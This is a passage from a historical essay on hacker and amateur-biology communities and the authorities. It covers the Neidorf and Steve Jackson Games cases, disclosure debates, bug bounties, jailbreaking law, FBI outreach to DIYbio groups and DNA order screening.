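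The government dropped every charge against Neidorf in July 1990, after four days of trial. Denning (1991), who advised the defence as a computer scientist, gives its side of the story in *The United States vs. Craig Neidorf*. Neidorf's lawyer showed a telephone-company witness two pamphlets that anyone could order by phone, for $13 and $21. The witness agreed that they contained more about the 911 system than *Phrack* had printed. The document in *Phrack* had no passwords, dial-in numbers or descriptions of flaws. Telephone-company security staff had also known for nine months that the document was on a public computer before anyone told the Secret Service how dangerous it was. The trial cost Neidorf and his family $100,000.

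Denning thought the government could have avoided all this by asking neutral experts instead of ones who worked for the supposed victim. She did not think *Phrack* was innocent. One of its guides told readers not to damage systems, but also to alter any files necessary to hide their visit. But she found no more about breaking into computers in *Phrack* than in professional journals. The phreaks had similarly found AT&T's tones in a library.

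The same document led agents to Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher in Austin, Texas, because an employee had kept a copy on a bulletin board he ran at home. On 1 March 1990 agents searched the company and took three computers, more than 300 disks and the draft of a book almost ready for sale. The company's own bulletin board welcomed callers to the home of "the world's oldest and largest secret conspiracy". This was a joke from one of its games, but the agent in charge apparently concluded that the board was for hackers.

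Eight employees lost their jobs because the seizure delayed the company's income. In *Judge's Decision in SJ Games vs. Secret Service* (1993), Judge Sam Sparks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas noted that prosecutors had still charged nobody three years after the seizure. He found that a few hours of enquiry would have shown that the company was a legitimate publisher. Agents could also have copied the files and returned everything within eight days, but they kept most of it until late June. Sparks awarded the company about $51,000, plus $1,000 to each of the five plaintiffs. He found no lasting loss, because publicity from the raid had increased sales after 1990.

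Mitchell Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, and the writer John Perry Barlow set up the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in mid-1990 in response to the crackdown. Hackers now had a permanent legal defence organisation, which the phreaks never had. The EFF hired a lawyer who argued in two briefs that Neidorf's newsletter deserved the same protection as a printed one. The judge rejected its motion, but Neidorf went free because of the pamphlets. The EFF had more success with Jackson's lawsuit, which it joined in 1991.

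### Who should learn of a flaw first

The 911 document would have been little use to an intruder, but details of flaws in widely used software could be very useful. Security specialists argued over this information during the 1990s.

The case for secrecy is that many attackers cannot find flaws on their own, so publishing a flaw lets them exploit it before users can protect themselves. CERT, a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, issued public warnings that often left out how an attack worked. But secrecy also spares vendors embarrassment, and so removes much of their reason to pay for repairs.

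Full disclosure means publishing everything about a security flaw at once. Scott Chasin founded a mailing list called Bugtraq for this purpose in November 1993, and hackers, university staff and NASA employees were soon posting to it. *From subversives to CEOs*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes the argument that followed. Supporters said that attackers already knew many of the methods, and that administrators needed the details to check their own machines. Opponents said that publication helped attackers, and that using it to force vendors to act was close to extortion. A column in InfoWorld complained that one faction of the security industry wanted such material outlawed. Chasin started screening Bugtraq posts in 1995 to reduce the noise, and moderators later kept out credit-card numbers and programs with hidden malicious code.

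Coordinated disclosure means telling a system's owner about a flaw first, and the public only after the owner has had time to fix it. Denning describes an early form at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that would briefly delay an article if it exposed working systems to attack. Without a deadline, an owner who stalls can keep a flaw secret indefinitely, so in 2000 CERT adopted a policy of publishing after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has generally allowed 90 days since 2014.

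Microsoft took the most public criticism. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. The company denied that this was a security flaw, because the tool worked only for someone who already had administrator access. Hackers then made their demonstrations harder to ignore. L0pht, a Boston group, mocked Microsoft in a long message about the group's new password-cracking program. The Cult of the Dead Cow, another group, released a program that let attackers take over Windows machines easily.

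Microsoft began talking to its critics that summer, when some of its staff had dinner with three of them in Las Vegas. One critic called the dinner a good first effort, while another, Peiter Zatko of L0pht, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority. Microsoft hired people from the hacker scene, including Window Snyder, who started a conference that brought outside hackers to the company.

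Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' campaign with much of this change, in a history that relies heavily on interviews with hackers. Customers had other reasons to complain by 2002. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a self-spreading program, infected hundreds of thousands of servers through a flaw in Microsoft's web software. A security firm had published details of the flaw a month earlier, when Microsoft released a repair, but many owners had not installed it. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued that detailed publication had helped people write that year's worms. The outbreak probably increased the pressure on Microsoft, but it also weakened the case for full disclosure, because publishing a flaw can push a vendor to write a repair but cannot make millions of users install it.

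### From hackers to employees

Publishing flaws gave hackers a public record of their skill. In *Wearing Many Hats*, the 2022 report from which the shorter history comes, Goerzen and Coleman argue that hackers used this record, along with publicity stunts and friendly journalists, to present themselves as experts companies could trust. On Bugtraq, they dealt directly with administrators, academics and vendors' staff. Some dropped their pseudonyms to take credit for their work. Around 2000, L0pht became part of a security company called @stake.

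They were also lucky in their timing. The dot-com boom, fears that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium and the attacks of September 2001 all increased spending on security. Hackers also had more possible employers than the phreaks, who had few telephone companies to try if AT&T turned them away. A hacker whom Microsoft disliked could work for its competitors, its customers or a consultancy.

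A later article in Phrack described long-standing resentment of hackers who became "corporate sellouts" and attacked the US military's efforts to recruit hackers. Histories of hackers who became professionals follow those who succeeded, so they don't show how many others kept breaking into computers or lost interest.

### How a bug bounty works

To run a bug bounty, an owner lists the systems people may attack, the methods they must avoid and the likely reward for each kind of flaw. Anyone who finds a flaw sends a private report with enough detail for the owner's staff to reproduce the attack. The staff, or a contractor, reject mistaken and duplicate reports, and the owner usually pays only the first person to report a flaw. The owner then fixes the flaw and may let the finder publish the details. The browser company Netscape ran one of the earliest bounties in 1995. Google started paying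 for flaws in 2010 and Facebook in 2011, and some AI companies now pay for jailbreaks.

Hack the Pentagon, the US government's first bug bounty, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 and covered five public Department of Defense websites. The first report arrived after 13 minutes. The Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016) lists 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, 138 of which described valid flaws that nobody else had reported. The department's earlier security tests had missed these flaws, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites* reported that individual payments ranged from $100 to $15,000 and that the department fixed most of the flaws within two days.

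The contract cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. This comparison probably overstates the saving, because nobody did that audit and the contract price leaves out the staff who stood by to make repairs. The test also covered only public websites, not internal networks or weapons. But 138 repaired flaws for $150,000 is a good result even if the true saving was much smaller.

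Participants also got written permission for hacking that could otherwise have led to prosecution. In November 2016 the department extended similar legal protection to anyone who reported flaws in its public websites and followed its rules, even when it offered no prize.

### Pay, silence and ignored reports

Bug bounties pay most participants little. Hack the Pentagon paid about $75,000 to 117 hackers, or roughly $640 each, and more than 90% of those who registered earned nothing. *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*, a news report on a week-long successor in July 2022, lists $75,000 in bounties for 349 usable reports, or about $215 per report before bonuses. In 2009, three prominent researchers launched a campaign called "No More Free Bugs" because vendors were getting valuable work for nothing.

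Supporters reply that nobody has to take part, and that a good record can lead to a job. A bounty also does not have to match the highest bid, because many finders would rather see a flaw repaired than sell it to someone who will exploit it. This defence is fair for bounties on common website flaws, which have few other buyers, but weaker for rare flaws in phones and operating systems, which spies and criminals will pay a great deal for.

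Many private programmes also forbid finders to publish without the owner's consent. Owners say that early publication endangers users, but that risk justifies only a delay, not a permanent ban. Uber used its bounty programme to hide a 2016 breach in which two intruders took data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The company paid them $100,000, and they signed promises of secrecy. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, over the cover-up.

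Some system owners ignore bug reports or respond with threats. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* describes researchers who fear being sued or prosecuted by the companies and authorities they are trying to help. A bounty does little to make an unwilling owner fix a bug, because the owner controls both the payment and the repair. Finders can still set a deadline and publish the bug when it passes, unless they have already signed an agreement not to.

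### Jailbroken phones and a jailbroken console

Copyright law restricted people who wanted to alter devices they owned. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in a phone. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. The EFF requested an exemption for phone jailbreaking. Apple objected that jailbreaking an iPhone infringed its copyright, and warned that people with modified phones might be able to crash phone masts. The Librarian granted the exemption in July 2010.

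The exemption protected people who jailbroke their own phones but did not legalise distributing the tools, and it would lapse unless the Librarian renewed it. The Librarian did renew it, and in 2015 extended it to tablets, but in 2024 refused a similar request for research on AI models. Apple could still fix the flaws that jailbreaks relied on, and did so in one update after another.

Those repairs made a working jailbreak scarcer and more valuable to anyone who kept it secret. In 2015 Zerodium, a company that bought software flaws and sold them to governments, offered $1 million for a way to jailbreak the latest iPhone software through a web page. Apple announced its first bug bounty the following year, with a top prize of $200,000, so a hobbyist who gave away a jailbreak could now be giving up a large payment.

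Sony responded to jailbreaking with a lawsuit. George Hotz had become famous at 17 for unlocking the iPhone from AT&T's network. In January 2010 he announced that he had broken into the PlayStation 3, and that spring Sony removed a feature that let owners run the Linux operating system on it. In January 2011 Hotz published a key that let owners run software Sony had not approved, which opened the way to both homemade and pirated games. The phone exemption did not cover consoles, and Sony sued him and several others that month under copyright law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sony and Hotz settled that spring. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent order not to tamper with Sony's products.

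The order bound Hotz, but copies of the key were already widely available online. In April the activist network Anonymous attacked Sony's websites to protest the lawsuit. Later that month intruders stole personal data from about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, and Sony kept the network offline for more than three weeks. Nobody has shown that the intruders were avenging Hotz, who condemned the theft, so only the protest attacks were clearly a response to the lawsuit. Facebook hired Hotz within months. In 2012 the Librarian refused an exemption for consoles, partly because of the risk of piracy.

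### The 2022 charging policy

In 2021 the Copyright Office, which advises the Librarian on these exemptions, recommended a definition of good-faith security research. The Justice Department adopted it in May 2022 for cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under *9-48.000*, a section of the department's manual for prosecutors, they should decline a case if the evidence shows such research. To qualify, the researcher must enter a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

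The Department of Justice policy also bars prosecutors from bringing a case just because someone broke a public website's terms of service. The Supreme Court had already pushed the department in this direction in 2021, when it narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*. Announcing the policy, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research. If so, the policy did more to reassure researchers than to change what prosecutors did.

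EFF called the Justice Department's policy a good start but objected to the word "solely". Prosecutors could argue that a hacker who reports a flaw but also wants a fee or a conference talk has mixed motives. Owners can also withdraw permission with a clear cease-and-desist letter, after which the department treats further access as unauthorised. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace*, adds that the policy may not protect a researcher who threatens to publish unless the company pays.

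Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court, a later administration can withdraw it, and it does not affect state or foreign law. In Britain, ministers have promised researchers a legal defence, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (2026) reported that the draft covered only accredited British nationals, about 300 people at the time. They would also have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Portugal bases protection on conduct, so an amateur can qualify without a professional certificate. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* lists the conditions, which include causing no disruption and deleting any data within ten days of the repair.

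The largest gap is private lawsuits, which no charging policy can prevent. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risks in Britain or the United States, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers mentioned contract law, including terms of service, far more often than any hacking statute. They discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades, so the interviews cannot show how much the 2022 policy helped.

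Some security researchers had abandoned projects. Others had found flaws and told nobody, so the flaws went unrepaired and the finders held information worth stealing. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes a researcher who had a private stock of flaws. A stranger offered a large sum for the flaws and a promise of silence. The researcher refused, but admitted considering it because the money would have been enough to move the whole family to a better neighbourhood.

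## Amateur biologists, the FBI and the regulators, 2004 to 2026

American amateur biologists, like the hackers of 1990, first met the authorities through a raid and a failed prosecution. This time the authorities changed their approach quickly. Sixteen months after a judge dismissed the case, the FBI invited amateurs to speak at a biotechnology conference it held.

Amateur biologists had to get past the price of equipment, the years of training and suppliers who sold only to institutions, rather than one company's restrictions. For them, an unlock was a way around one of these barriers, such as a cheap copy of a laboratory machine or a friend who could order bacteria.

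### The case against Steve Kurtz

Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, made exhibits about biotechnology with a group called the Critical Art Ensemble. One morning in May 2004 he found that his wife, Hope, had died of heart failure in her sleep. He called 911, and the responders noticed petri dishes, laboratory equipment and books on germ warfare. According to *Exhibit showcases Buffalo artist's legal battle* (Thompson, 2008), a terrorism task force then sent dozens of agents to the house while television crews filmed. Investigators kept Kurtz out of his home for eight days, took his car and temporarily froze his bank accounts.

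The equipment was for an exhibit on genetically modified food, and the books were for a project that criticised germ-warfare programmes. The bacteria were harmless. Prosecutors still charged Kurtz in June with two counts each of mail fraud and wire fraud. According to CAA News' *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008), the charges concerned $256 worth of bacteria from Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh. Prosecutors said that Kurtz, as an individual, was not eligible to buy them. Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008) reported that the use of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, raised the maximum sentence from five years to 20.

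Ferrell, who had cancer and suffered a series of strokes during the case, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in October 2007 and paid a $500 fine. Kurtz refused any deal. On 21 April 2008 Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face". *Artist cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (eipcp, 2008) explains that this meant the alleged acts would not have been crimes even if prosecutors had proved them all. The government did not appeal. In July Kurtz was still waiting for his computer, research notes and laboratory equipment.

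Prosecutors said they had acted to protect the public and that the group's politics played no part. Kurtz believed they needed a charge to justify an expensive raid. The initial response was reasonable, because anthrax sent by post in 2001 had killed five people and infected 17 others, and anyone who finds bacteria in a house with a body has good reason to call a specialist. But the prosecution continued for years after the authorities knew the bacteria were harmless, which is much harder to defend.

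Amateurs remembered the case. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) reported that many of them took it as a sign that the public might be shut out of science. Zimmer (2009), in *The Worry of Biohacking*, complained that a newspaper article on the dangers of home biology did not mention the one person the authorities had arrested and charged for it.

### Who joined DIYbio

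Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded DIYbio in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2008. Bobe worked on a genome project at Harvard, and Cowell had worked for iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams design and build altered organisms. They started an online message board, and small groups began meeting in bars to try simple experiments, such as extracting DNA from strawberries.

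The 2008 recession helped the movement grow, according to *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Shrinking biotechnology companies sold used machines on eBay, and the movement attracted graduates and skilled professionals hit by the recession. Within about two years, people were pooling money and donated equipment to open community laboratories. Genspace opened in a former bank building in Brooklyn in December 2010, and another laboratory followed in Sunnyvale, California. Membership typically cost $85 to $100 a month.

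Grushkin and colleagues surveyed the movement in early 2013 and got 359 replies, 82% of them from the United States. Of the respondents, 27% had a master's degree and 19% had a doctorate. Only 8% worked exclusively at home. The others used community laboratories, shared workshops called hackerspaces, or university, company and government laboratories.

The survey found mostly beginners, although newspapers had warned that amateurs might start an epidemic. In the previous two years, 45% of respondents had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised a gene, which the report calls a first step in basic bioengineering. Of the 210 people who answered a question about safety levels, twelve had worked with organisms that required more than minimal precautions. Most of that work used human cell lines, which do not cause disease themselves but can carry infections.

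The survey was voluntary, and anyone with a dangerous project had good reason not to answer it. Grushkin was also vice-president of Genspace, so he had an interest in reassuring the public. But the survey's finding of low skill fits other accounts. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that amateurs struggled with even basic experiments because much laboratory skill is hard to learn from written instructions. It adds that the members who did more advanced work tended to be trained biologists.

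The amateurs' best early results were cheaper tools. About 40% of those surveyed had built some of their own equipment. One group designed a $600 kit version of a machine for copying DNA that normally cost more than $2,000, and put the plans online. Most members shared their work freely, with 73% leaning towards openness and 6% towards privacy. Sharing was less risky for them than it had been for the phone phreaks, since most of what they did was legal.

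One project also exposed a gap in federal rules. In June 2013 a group in California raised almost $500,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to make a plant that glowed in the dark, and promised seeds to more than 6,000 backers. The US Department of Agriculture regulated one common way of inserting genes into plants but not the one the group planned to use for the seeds, so the group could send them across the country without review. Kickstarter soon banned genetically modified organisms as rewards, but federal law had not changed by the time the group gave up in 2017. It never delivered a glowing plant, and the biology turned out to be a bigger obstacle than Kickstarter's ban or federal law.

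### How the FBI's outreach worked

The FBI set up a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate in 2006. It placed at least one specially trained agent, called a coordinator, in each of its 56 field offices. Coordinators handle chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats, and they are supposed to know the universities, companies and laboratories in their area before an incident happens.

Professional biologists did not trust the bureau either. After the anthrax attacks, some scientists helping the FBI as experts objected that agents treated them like suspects. In a poll that AAAS describes, only about a third of researchers were comfortable sharing details of their work with federal agents, and 14% were comfortable with the FBI monitoring it. Kavita Berger, a biosecurity specialist at AAAS who had helped run the poll, invited the bureau to speak at a meeting in 2008. The two organisations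 then began planning events together.

Edward You, a biochemist who had worked in gene therapy and cancer research before joining the FBI, ran the outreach from headquarters. In August 2009, the bureau held a conference in San Francisco, its first on synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. AAAS, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services helped organise it. Bobe gave a talk on DIYbio to an audience of agents, academics, company representatives and other amateurs. Edward You later compared his role to a matchmaker's, because the main aim was to introduce people to the agents in their cities.

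Genspace shows how this worked. The FBI co-sponsored the iGEM competition in November 2009 and sent agents to speak. Ellen Jorgensen, a biologist who became Genspace's president, had heard about Kurtz and was wary at first, but she decided that a laboratory in New York would do better to approach the FBI first. She introduced herself to the coordinator from Boston, who arranged a meeting with his New York counterpart. The FBI, the city police, DIYbio and a group of artists from Columbia University then held a workshop together. When Genspace opened a year later, a senior agent from the FBI's New York office came to the party. The Boston coordinator became a regular at DIYbio meetings there.

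At some of the meetings with AAAS, coordinators and professional researchers also worked through imaginary incidents together. Afterwards, a coordinator who received a worrying report could call specialists at headquarters, who could bring in the bureau's laboratory or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The FBI wanted information in return. In a 2010 talk, Edward You asked amateurs to watch for suspicious behaviour and to tell the bureau if it had misjudged a risk or missed a new one. He also urged them to contact their members of Congress about bills that might restrict their work. He said lawmakers might see no need for new rules if amateurs and the FBI could show that they were dealing with safety together. The offer was attractive, but it also put some pressure on the audience by implying that the alternative to cooperation was regulation.

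Amateurs mainly wanted to avoid another Kurtz case. They hoped that if a neighbour reported a strange smell or a stack of petri dishes, the call would reach an agent who already knew the laboratory. Grushkin and colleagues thought the meetings had helped agents respond better to false alarms. This is plausible, though they give no example of a raid that the outreach prevented.

In an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in about 2017, You described the aim as a "neighborhood watch" for biology. He said the bureau had identified no threats in amateur laboratories, though this may be as much because amateurs could do little as because the watch worked well. The amateurs had been more useful in telling the FBI where the technology was heading. He often recalled a group of students who told him that other scientists were learning to engineer yeast to make ingredients for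 medicines, and warned that a drug cartel might one day use the same approach to make opioids.

### Codes of ethics and safety advice

In 2011 the Wilson Center and DIYbio brought together leading amateurs from Europe and the United States to write codes of ethics. The European group met in London in May, and the Americans finished their draft in July. Both codes called for openness, public education, safe practices and only peaceful uses. The Americans added that tinkering leads to insight and innovation. The Europeans included modesty, which they explained as "Know you don't know everything", and a promise to remain accountable for their actions and for upholding the code.

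Neither code appointed anyone to investigate complaints or punish members, and not every amateur signed up. Edward You has said that the code grew out of the FBI's outreach, but in a later interview, *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror* in Issues in Science and Technology, he described his role as indirect. The FBI had helped amateurs get to know one another, but the amateurs wrote the rules at meetings that other people organised.

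The community laboratories had more control over daily work, because they could turn people away. Genspace's directors assessed every new member and project. If a project was beyond their expertise, they consulted a committee of university professors and safety officers. BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley, made everyone, including people with years of professional experience, take a safety course before using its wet laboratory. Members who wanted to use an organism not on an approved list had to ask a safety committee, which could change or reject the experiment.

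In January 2013 DIYbio launched a free online service that passed amateurs' questions to professional biosafety specialists, so people without a committee could also get expert advice. Beginners could use it without joining a laboratory or admitting a mistake to the authorities. But they had to realise that they needed advice, and the service could not check whether they followed it.

There were still gaps. About 38% of those surveyed worked in more than one place, and some carried parts of their experiments between laboratories. Eight of 212 respondents took their waste to university laboratories, which may not have known about it. These practices posed little danger while nearly everyone used harmless organisms, but they would be more dangerous if amateurs started using riskier ones.

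Amateurs were also divided about regulation. Three-quarters of those surveyed opposed more government oversight at the time, but 43% thought it should come in future. One wanted new rules if people could ever make the polio virus at home. The Harvard biologist George Church had proposed licences for amateurs who engineer organisms. Opponents warned that strict rules would drive people to work in secret. Nobody had tested either idea in the United States, where in 2010 the government had recommended "prudent vigilance" and no new regulations.

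### Friends or informants

Most early accounts of the outreach came from people who had helped run it. The 2011 report by AAAS, the FBI's partner, quoted amateurs who were pleased with the results, though it acknowledged that others were not. Even Cowell, who liked the Boston coordinator, said there was "a shadow of it feeling sinister".

In 2012, the FBI invited amateur biologists from around the world to a three-day meeting in Walnut Creek, California. The anthropologist Michael Scroggins, in *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*, reports that agents repeatedly said they worked for the "new FBI", which they described as preferring a calm conversation to breaking down a door. Agents also recalled that the hijackers of September 2001 had trained at American flight schools, and suggested that better contacts with instructors might have exposed them. This implied that a community laboratory could train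 a terrorist without knowing it. In the evenings, some guests swapped advice on how to work with the FBI or around it.

The journalist Howard Wolinsky reported in *EMBO Reports* in 2016 that the FBI had had some success with American amateurs, but that many Europeans still doubted its motives. They had practical reasons for caution. An American laboratory that befriended its local FBI coordinator gained a contact who might help it in a crisis. An American agent could do little to protect a laboratory in Paris or Berlin, and police in other countries seldom had anyone in a similar role. Edward You likes to tell the story of visitors who went home from an FBI meeting and introduced themselves to their national police, who had no idea who they were or what they were doing.

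In a 2015 article, *Is an FBI Agent a DIY Biologist Like Any Other?*, Sara Tocchetti and Sara Angeli Aguiton went further and argued that the outreach helped to define amateurs as a security risk. The FBI's choice of staff supports their argument. Edward You told amateurs that the bureau's reason for contacting them was not that they were a threat, yet the agents who came to their meetings dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Few other hobbies get that kind of attention, and anyone who heard about it might reasonably assume that amateur biology was dangerous.

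But newspapers were already suggesting that amateurs would brew anthrax in their bathtubs by the time the FBI contacted DIYbio, so the FBI did not create the fear. Some officials would probably have taken an interest in the movement anyway, and amateurs had more say at a conference than Kurtz had during the raid. The strongest evidence for the critics is that the outreach concentrated on crimes amateurs might commit, even though the FBI's suspect in the worst recent attack, the anthrax case, was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with a top-secret clearance.

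The meetings also helped the movement spread. Amateurs had no university or professional association to pay their travel costs, so FBI conferences gave many of them a rare chance to meet in person. People who came to learn about security also shared their experience with landlords, insurance and recruiting members. The FBI gained more contacts among amateurs and helped increase the number of laboratories it wanted to watch.

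The friendly relationship had not faced a serious test. Palmer, a biosecurity researcher, told Vice that the FBI was willing to answer questions about its involvement, but no "triggering event" had yet occurred. An accident or attack linked to a community laboratory would show whether agents still turned to the people they knew or went back to raids.

### Gene-editing kits and public injections

After 2012, a gene-editing method called CRISPR made it much easier and cheaper to change an organism's DNA at a chosen point. Josiah Zayner, a biophysicist who had worked at NASA, started selling kits through his company, The ODIN, that let customers edit harmless bacteria at home. The kits reached people who had never joined a laboratory or spoken to a safety committee.

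Germany responded first. In January 2017 its federal consumer protection and food safety office warned that anyone who used such kits to modify organisms outside a licensed laboratory could be fined up to €50,000 or, in some cases, imprisoned. Germany had regulated genetic engineering strictly since 1990, and the office was reminding hobbyists that the rules covered them too. That spring the Bavarian authorities found potentially harmful bacteria in kits from Zayner's company, and Germany banned imports of the kits. A code of ethics would probably not have revealed this defect, because customers could hardly have tested for it at home.

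Zayner then moved from experimenting on bacteria to experimenting on himself. At a San Francisco conference in October 2017, he livestreamed himself injecting his arm with DNA meant to increase muscle growth. The injection had no visible effect. The following month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that selling gene therapies for people to use on themselves, or kits to make them, was against the law. The FDA also warned consumers about the risks, but its statement was aimed at sellers and did not create a new offence for people who experimented on themselves.

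Others copied Zayner's public injection. In February 2018 Aaron Traywick, who ran a small biotechnology company, injected himself with an untested herpes treatment in front of an audience in Texas. Zayner told *The Atlantic* that month that he regretted injecting himself in public and feared somebody would get hurt. He spoke mainly about the people following his example, though the FDA's statement may also have influenced him.

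Zayner's regret did not last. In 2020 he and two associates made a homemade COVID-19 vaccine, took it and shared the experiment online. He had a doctorate, a business and a large audience, and publicity was part of his work, so an official warning could make his experiments more interesting to viewers.

California tried two other approaches in 2019. In May a state agency told Zayner it was investigating a complaint that he had practised medicine without a licence, but the inquiry ended without charges. In July the state passed the first American law aimed at home gene-editing kits. From January 2020, sellers had to state clearly on their websites and packaging that a gene-therapy kit was not for self-administration. The law left the kits on sale and did not punish people who ignored the label. The label might stop a buyer who mistook a kit for a medicine, but Zayner and his imitators already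 knew the kits were not medicines.

The rules affected organised groups more clearly than the self-experimenters. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) found that most German community laboratories avoided genetic modification altogether. In Britain, hobbyists who wanted to modify organisms needed a specialised, registered laboratory, which community groups could not afford. These restrictions worked because a laboratory with an address, a lease and a website has something to lose. They also blocked a lot of harmless work, since adding a gene to a harmless bacterium is a routine classroom exercise.

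Community laboratories also distanced themselves from the people who made headlines. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 amateurs in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022. Several Canadians insisted that "biohacking" was a separate movement and named Zayner as someone who was too careless about safety. (The article says he carried out the herpes injection, but that was Traywick.) One organiser said that regulators trusted the community laboratories because they recognised that "we're not Josiah Zayner". The organisers were protecting their reputation, but they had no power over Zayner because he did not need their equipment or approval.

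Regulators also had to weigh projects that might help patients. The Open Insulin Project began in a community laboratory in Oakland in 2015 and hopes to set up local production of insulin at $7 a vial. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* puts the price of commercial insulin at $175 to $300. Amateurs widely admire the project, but making a medicine safely and consistently is much harder than designing one. A Canadian member said "Oh, hell no" when Eireiner asked whether amateurs were better than institutions at solving such problems.

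### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories that need a new piece of DNA order it from a specialist company. The customer sends a sequence, written in the four letters that represent DNA's building blocks, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. A few suppliers therefore handle orders from many thousands of laboratories, so they are a convenient place to look for dangerous requests.

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer, a geneticist at Stony Brook University, showed that a virus could be rebuilt from mail-order DNA by recreating the polio virus. In 2006 a British reporter ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA, and the story caused a public outcry. Edward You told amateurs in 2010 that it had pushed the industry to adopt safety checks. Several large suppliers agreed on a common procedure for these checks in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

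To screen a DNA order, the supplier compares it with known sequences from dangerous organisms, and a specialist examines any match. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order, and the American guidance advises it to contact the FBI coordinator at the nearest field office. These are the same coordinators who visited community laboratories.

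Comparing the sequences in DNA orders works like a technical repair, because it blocks a dangerous order no matter who places it. It does not interfere with ordinary experiments or require amateurs to join a group or trust an FBI agent. Checking customers is less fair to amateurs, because a university address makes a request look legitimate, while a person at home must explain what the DNA is for. Ferrell and Kurtz faced the same distinction in 2004, when Ferrell, a geneticist, could order bacteria that Kurtz, an artist, could not.

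Screening depends on every supplier taking part, and in the United States it remained voluntary. In 2013, Grushkin and colleagues also foresaw that people could bypass suppliers if cheap machines let them make long pieces of DNA at home. They suggested that the arrival of such machines would be a better time to reconsider the rules than after a new wave of alarming headlines.

In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened their orders. The policy did not apply to amateurs who paid for their own supplies, but it would have affected many of them, because companies that wanted federally funded customers had to screen everyone's orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August without a new version. In December the European Commission proposed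 a law that would make screening compulsory for suppliers in the European Union.

Recent debate about these rules has focused on whether AI could help people design or make biological weapons. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, points out that existing pathogens can cause great harm without AI, and argues for tools that work whatever the source of the threat. Screening fits that description fairly well, since a supplier can check an order without knowing how the customer came up with it. It does less to stop someone who already has a dangerous organism, as the army scientist suspected of the anthrax attacks did.

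### The movement since the pandemic

DIYbio's online group had more than 5,100 members in 2022, up from 3,300 in 2013. But an online membership is free to keep, and the laboratories struggled. Eireiner dates the peak of the British movement to 2016 and 2017. The pandemic closed laboratories and cut their income from classes and membership fees. A community laboratory in Montreal closed its premises indefinitely in 2022, and the Toronto group appeared to be dormant. German groups coped better because they already did much of their organising online.

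The people involved were still not typical members of the public. Of the 152 people who answered Eireiner's 2021 survey, 76% had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one, which makes it hard to generalise about what untrained amateurs can do. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the gap between experts and beginners as a safeguard, but *DIY biology a risk in the making* replies that the gap can close. Community laboratories put novices beside trained scientists and teach them practical skills, and free university courses cover much of the theory. The objection is reasonable, since teaching is one of these laboratories' main purposes. But trained scientists working beside a novice may also notice a dangerous project, a check that is missing when someone learns alone.

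Canada has come closest to the relationship the FBI wanted. Its Public Health Agency, which oversees laboratory safety, held national meetings for amateurs in 2016 and 2020 and kept in touch with them between meetings. Canadian amateurs spoke more warmly of their regulator than British or German amateurs did of theirs, partly, they said, because it had not added any rules by early 2023. The agency had set out to learn whether amateurs endangered public health and concluded that guidance was enough. Most of the people who praised it were well-connected members of community laboratories, so people who work alone at home may have different opinions.

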